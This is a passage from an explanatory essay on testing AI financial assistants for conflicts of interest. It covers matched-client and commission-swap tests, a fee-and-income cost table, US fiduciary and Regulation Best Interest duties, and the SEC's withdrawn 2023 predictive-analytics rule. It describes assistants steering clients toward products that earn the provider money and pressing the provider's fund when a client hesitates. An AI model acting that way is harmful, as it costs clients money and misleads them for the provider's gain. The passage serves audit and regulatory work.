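If the provider's income is the cause, as the sponsorship was in the payday-loan recommendations, changing which product pays should change the advice.

To test for the influence of training text, an investigator can give the model two companies' accounts and swap the names. If the model prefers whichever accounts carry the famous name, it is responding to what it has read about the company rather than the figures. A strong brand can be a real business advantage, but the accounts should already reflect the sales it brings in. *Biased echoes* attributes the preferences it found mainly to training text. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it this way. The investor in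 its prompts wrote in English, had dollars to invest and asked for ticker symbols, so a model could reasonably have guessed that this person lived in the United States, where investors often prefer American shares. Repeating the question in euros, from an investor in Spain, would show how much that guess mattered.

A client's influence on the advice can look like good personal service. In *Biased echoes*, investors who said they would take little risk had as little as 0.67% of their money in the three most heavily traded stocks, compared with up to 38.18% for those willing to take a lot. Greater risk tolerance is a good reason to hold more shares and fewer bonds, but a weak reason to put over a third of one's savings into those three stocks. A tester can check whether enthusiasm alone has this effect by adding a sentence about an exciting company while keeping the client's finances and risk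 tolerance fixed.

The categories can overlap. A fund company might install a model that already favours technology shares and find that its technology fund sells well. Nobody designed that bias, but if managers notice it in the sales figures and do not correct it, it becomes an error they knowingly tolerate.

### A test for firms and regulators

The test needs several hundred invented clients who differ in age, income, debts, savings and plans. Many portfolios can suit the same person, so a panel of independent advisers should set an acceptable range for each client. The panel might allow 70% to 100% in shares for a 35-year-old saving for retirement, but no more than 30% for someone who needs the money in three years. It should also set limits on fees and on how much goes into any one company, sector or country.

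Some test clients should be in matched pairs that differ only in what the firm can earn from them. Suppose two people have identical pensions with identical fees, but one pension is already with the firm and the other is with a competitor. If the assistant tells the firm's customer to leave the money where it is and tells the other person to transfer it to the firm, the clients' needs can't explain the difference.

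The tester can also swap which product pays the firm a commission. Suppose a firm offers two bond funds, North and South, with the same fees and almost the same holdings. The tester submits 400 client profiles twice, once with a note in the system prompt that North pays the firm a commission and once with a note that South does. The assistant recommends the same fund both times for 300 clients. For 82 of the others, it recommends whichever fund pays the commission, and for 18 it recommends whichever fund doesn't. McNemar's statistic is (82 − 18)² / 100 = 41, far more than chance would normally produce. Moving the commission to a fund from its rival makes the assistant 64 / 400 = 16 percentage points more likely to recommend that fund.

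This test only works if the assistant has information about payments. At Schwab, people had decided in advance how much cash each portfolio would hold, so changing a note about commissions would have had no effect. The tester also needs to record the client's full cost and the provider's income for every recommendation. The table shows three portfolios for a client with $100,000. Suppose all three are suitable and equally risky, cash pays 1%, other investments earn 6%, and the provider's bank lends the cash at 4%.

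| Recommendation | Fees per year | Return given up | Total cost | Provider's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other companies' index funds | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| The provider's own funds | $600 | $0 | $600 | $500 |
| The provider's portfolio, with $10,000 in extra cash | $0 | $500 | $500 | $300 |

The last portfolio would look cheapest if we compared only fees. With the other columns included, it costs the client $400 a year more than the index funds and earns the provider $300.

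The tester compares every client's recommendation with the cheapest suitable alternative. If the extra cost is usually highest where the provider earns most, the provider's commercial interest is the likely cause, and the next step is to ask for contracts and internal analyses. If clients pay too much but the provider gains nothing, the training text is the more likely cause. An expensive option may include something a client values, such as help with taxes or access to a human adviser, so the panel has to judge whether that client wanted it.

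The test should use whole conversations as well as single questions, because an assistant might give a balanced first answer and then defend the provider's fund whenever the client hesitates. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, participants talked with an agent for at least ten turns before they rated their options again.

### Duties of US advisers and brokers

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser has a fiduciary duty to serve the client's best interests and not put its own first. The adviser must remove any conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. The Supreme Court held in 1963 that the SEC doesn't always have to prove an intent to harm clients. The duty also covers robo-advisers, as the note on JD Supra points out. The SEC's case against Schwab concerned what the company had told clients about its income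 from cash, which wasn't unlawful in itself.

Brokers carry out trades for customers and often earn commission on them. Since June 2020, an SEC rule called Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in an ordinary customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. The broker has to consider the investment's cost and risks, disclose important conflicts of interest, and reduce some of them. The rule usually doesn't require the broker to monitor the account after making the recommendation.

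Neither set of rules requires a firm to recommend the cheapest product. Charging an extra half a percentage point in fees can be lawful if the firm has a reasonable basis for the advice and has properly disclosed its interest. A small, consistent bias is therefore hard to challenge one recommendation at a time, but a firm would find it much harder to justify a pattern across hundreds of matched clients.

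These duties apply to a firm that uses a chatbot to advise its clients, but it is less clear what duties apply to a general assistant. The Advisers Act covers those in the business of giving advice about securities for compensation. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that the Act doesn't cover publishers of genuine, impersonal newsletters. An assistant that tells a user how to invest her savings doesn't look much like a newsletter, though its provider could argue that it sells general software, not investment advice.

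### The withdrawn proposal on predictive analytics

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in the technology advisers and brokers use to predict or guide investors' behaviour, including the design of trading apps as well as AI advice. Firms would have had to check whether their use of this technology put their own interests ahead of investors'. If it did, they would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, and disclosing it wouldn't have been enough.

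Supporters argued that software can learn what makes each customer trade and use that knowledge on millions of people at once. A disclosure written in advance can't describe a conflict that changes with every customer and every software update. Supporters also doubted that most investors would understand such a disclosure or act on it.

Opponents, including two of the SEC's five commissioners, objected that the definition of technology was broad enough to include ordinary spreadsheets and calculators. They argued that existing duties already covered harmful conflicts and the cost of checking every tool would discourage firms from offering useful ones. Many also thought the SEC was exceeding its powers by abandoning the usual approach of letting informed clients accept a conflict.

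Greubel and colleagues' findings support the proposal's premise, since telling people about the bank's interest didn't protect them. But critics were also right that the proposal was too broad. A spreadsheet that adds up a client's savings doesn't need the same scrutiny as a chatbot that recommends the firm's own fund. A narrower rule could have required firms to run matched-client tests on any system that recommends investments, keep the results and correct any bias in the firm's favour.

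The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, and said it would issue a new proposal if it decided to act in these areas again. The withdrawal left the older duties in place. They give the SEC good grounds to act when a firm conceals a conflict, as it did against Schwab, but they don't specify how a firm should check whether its AI favours products that earn the firm more.
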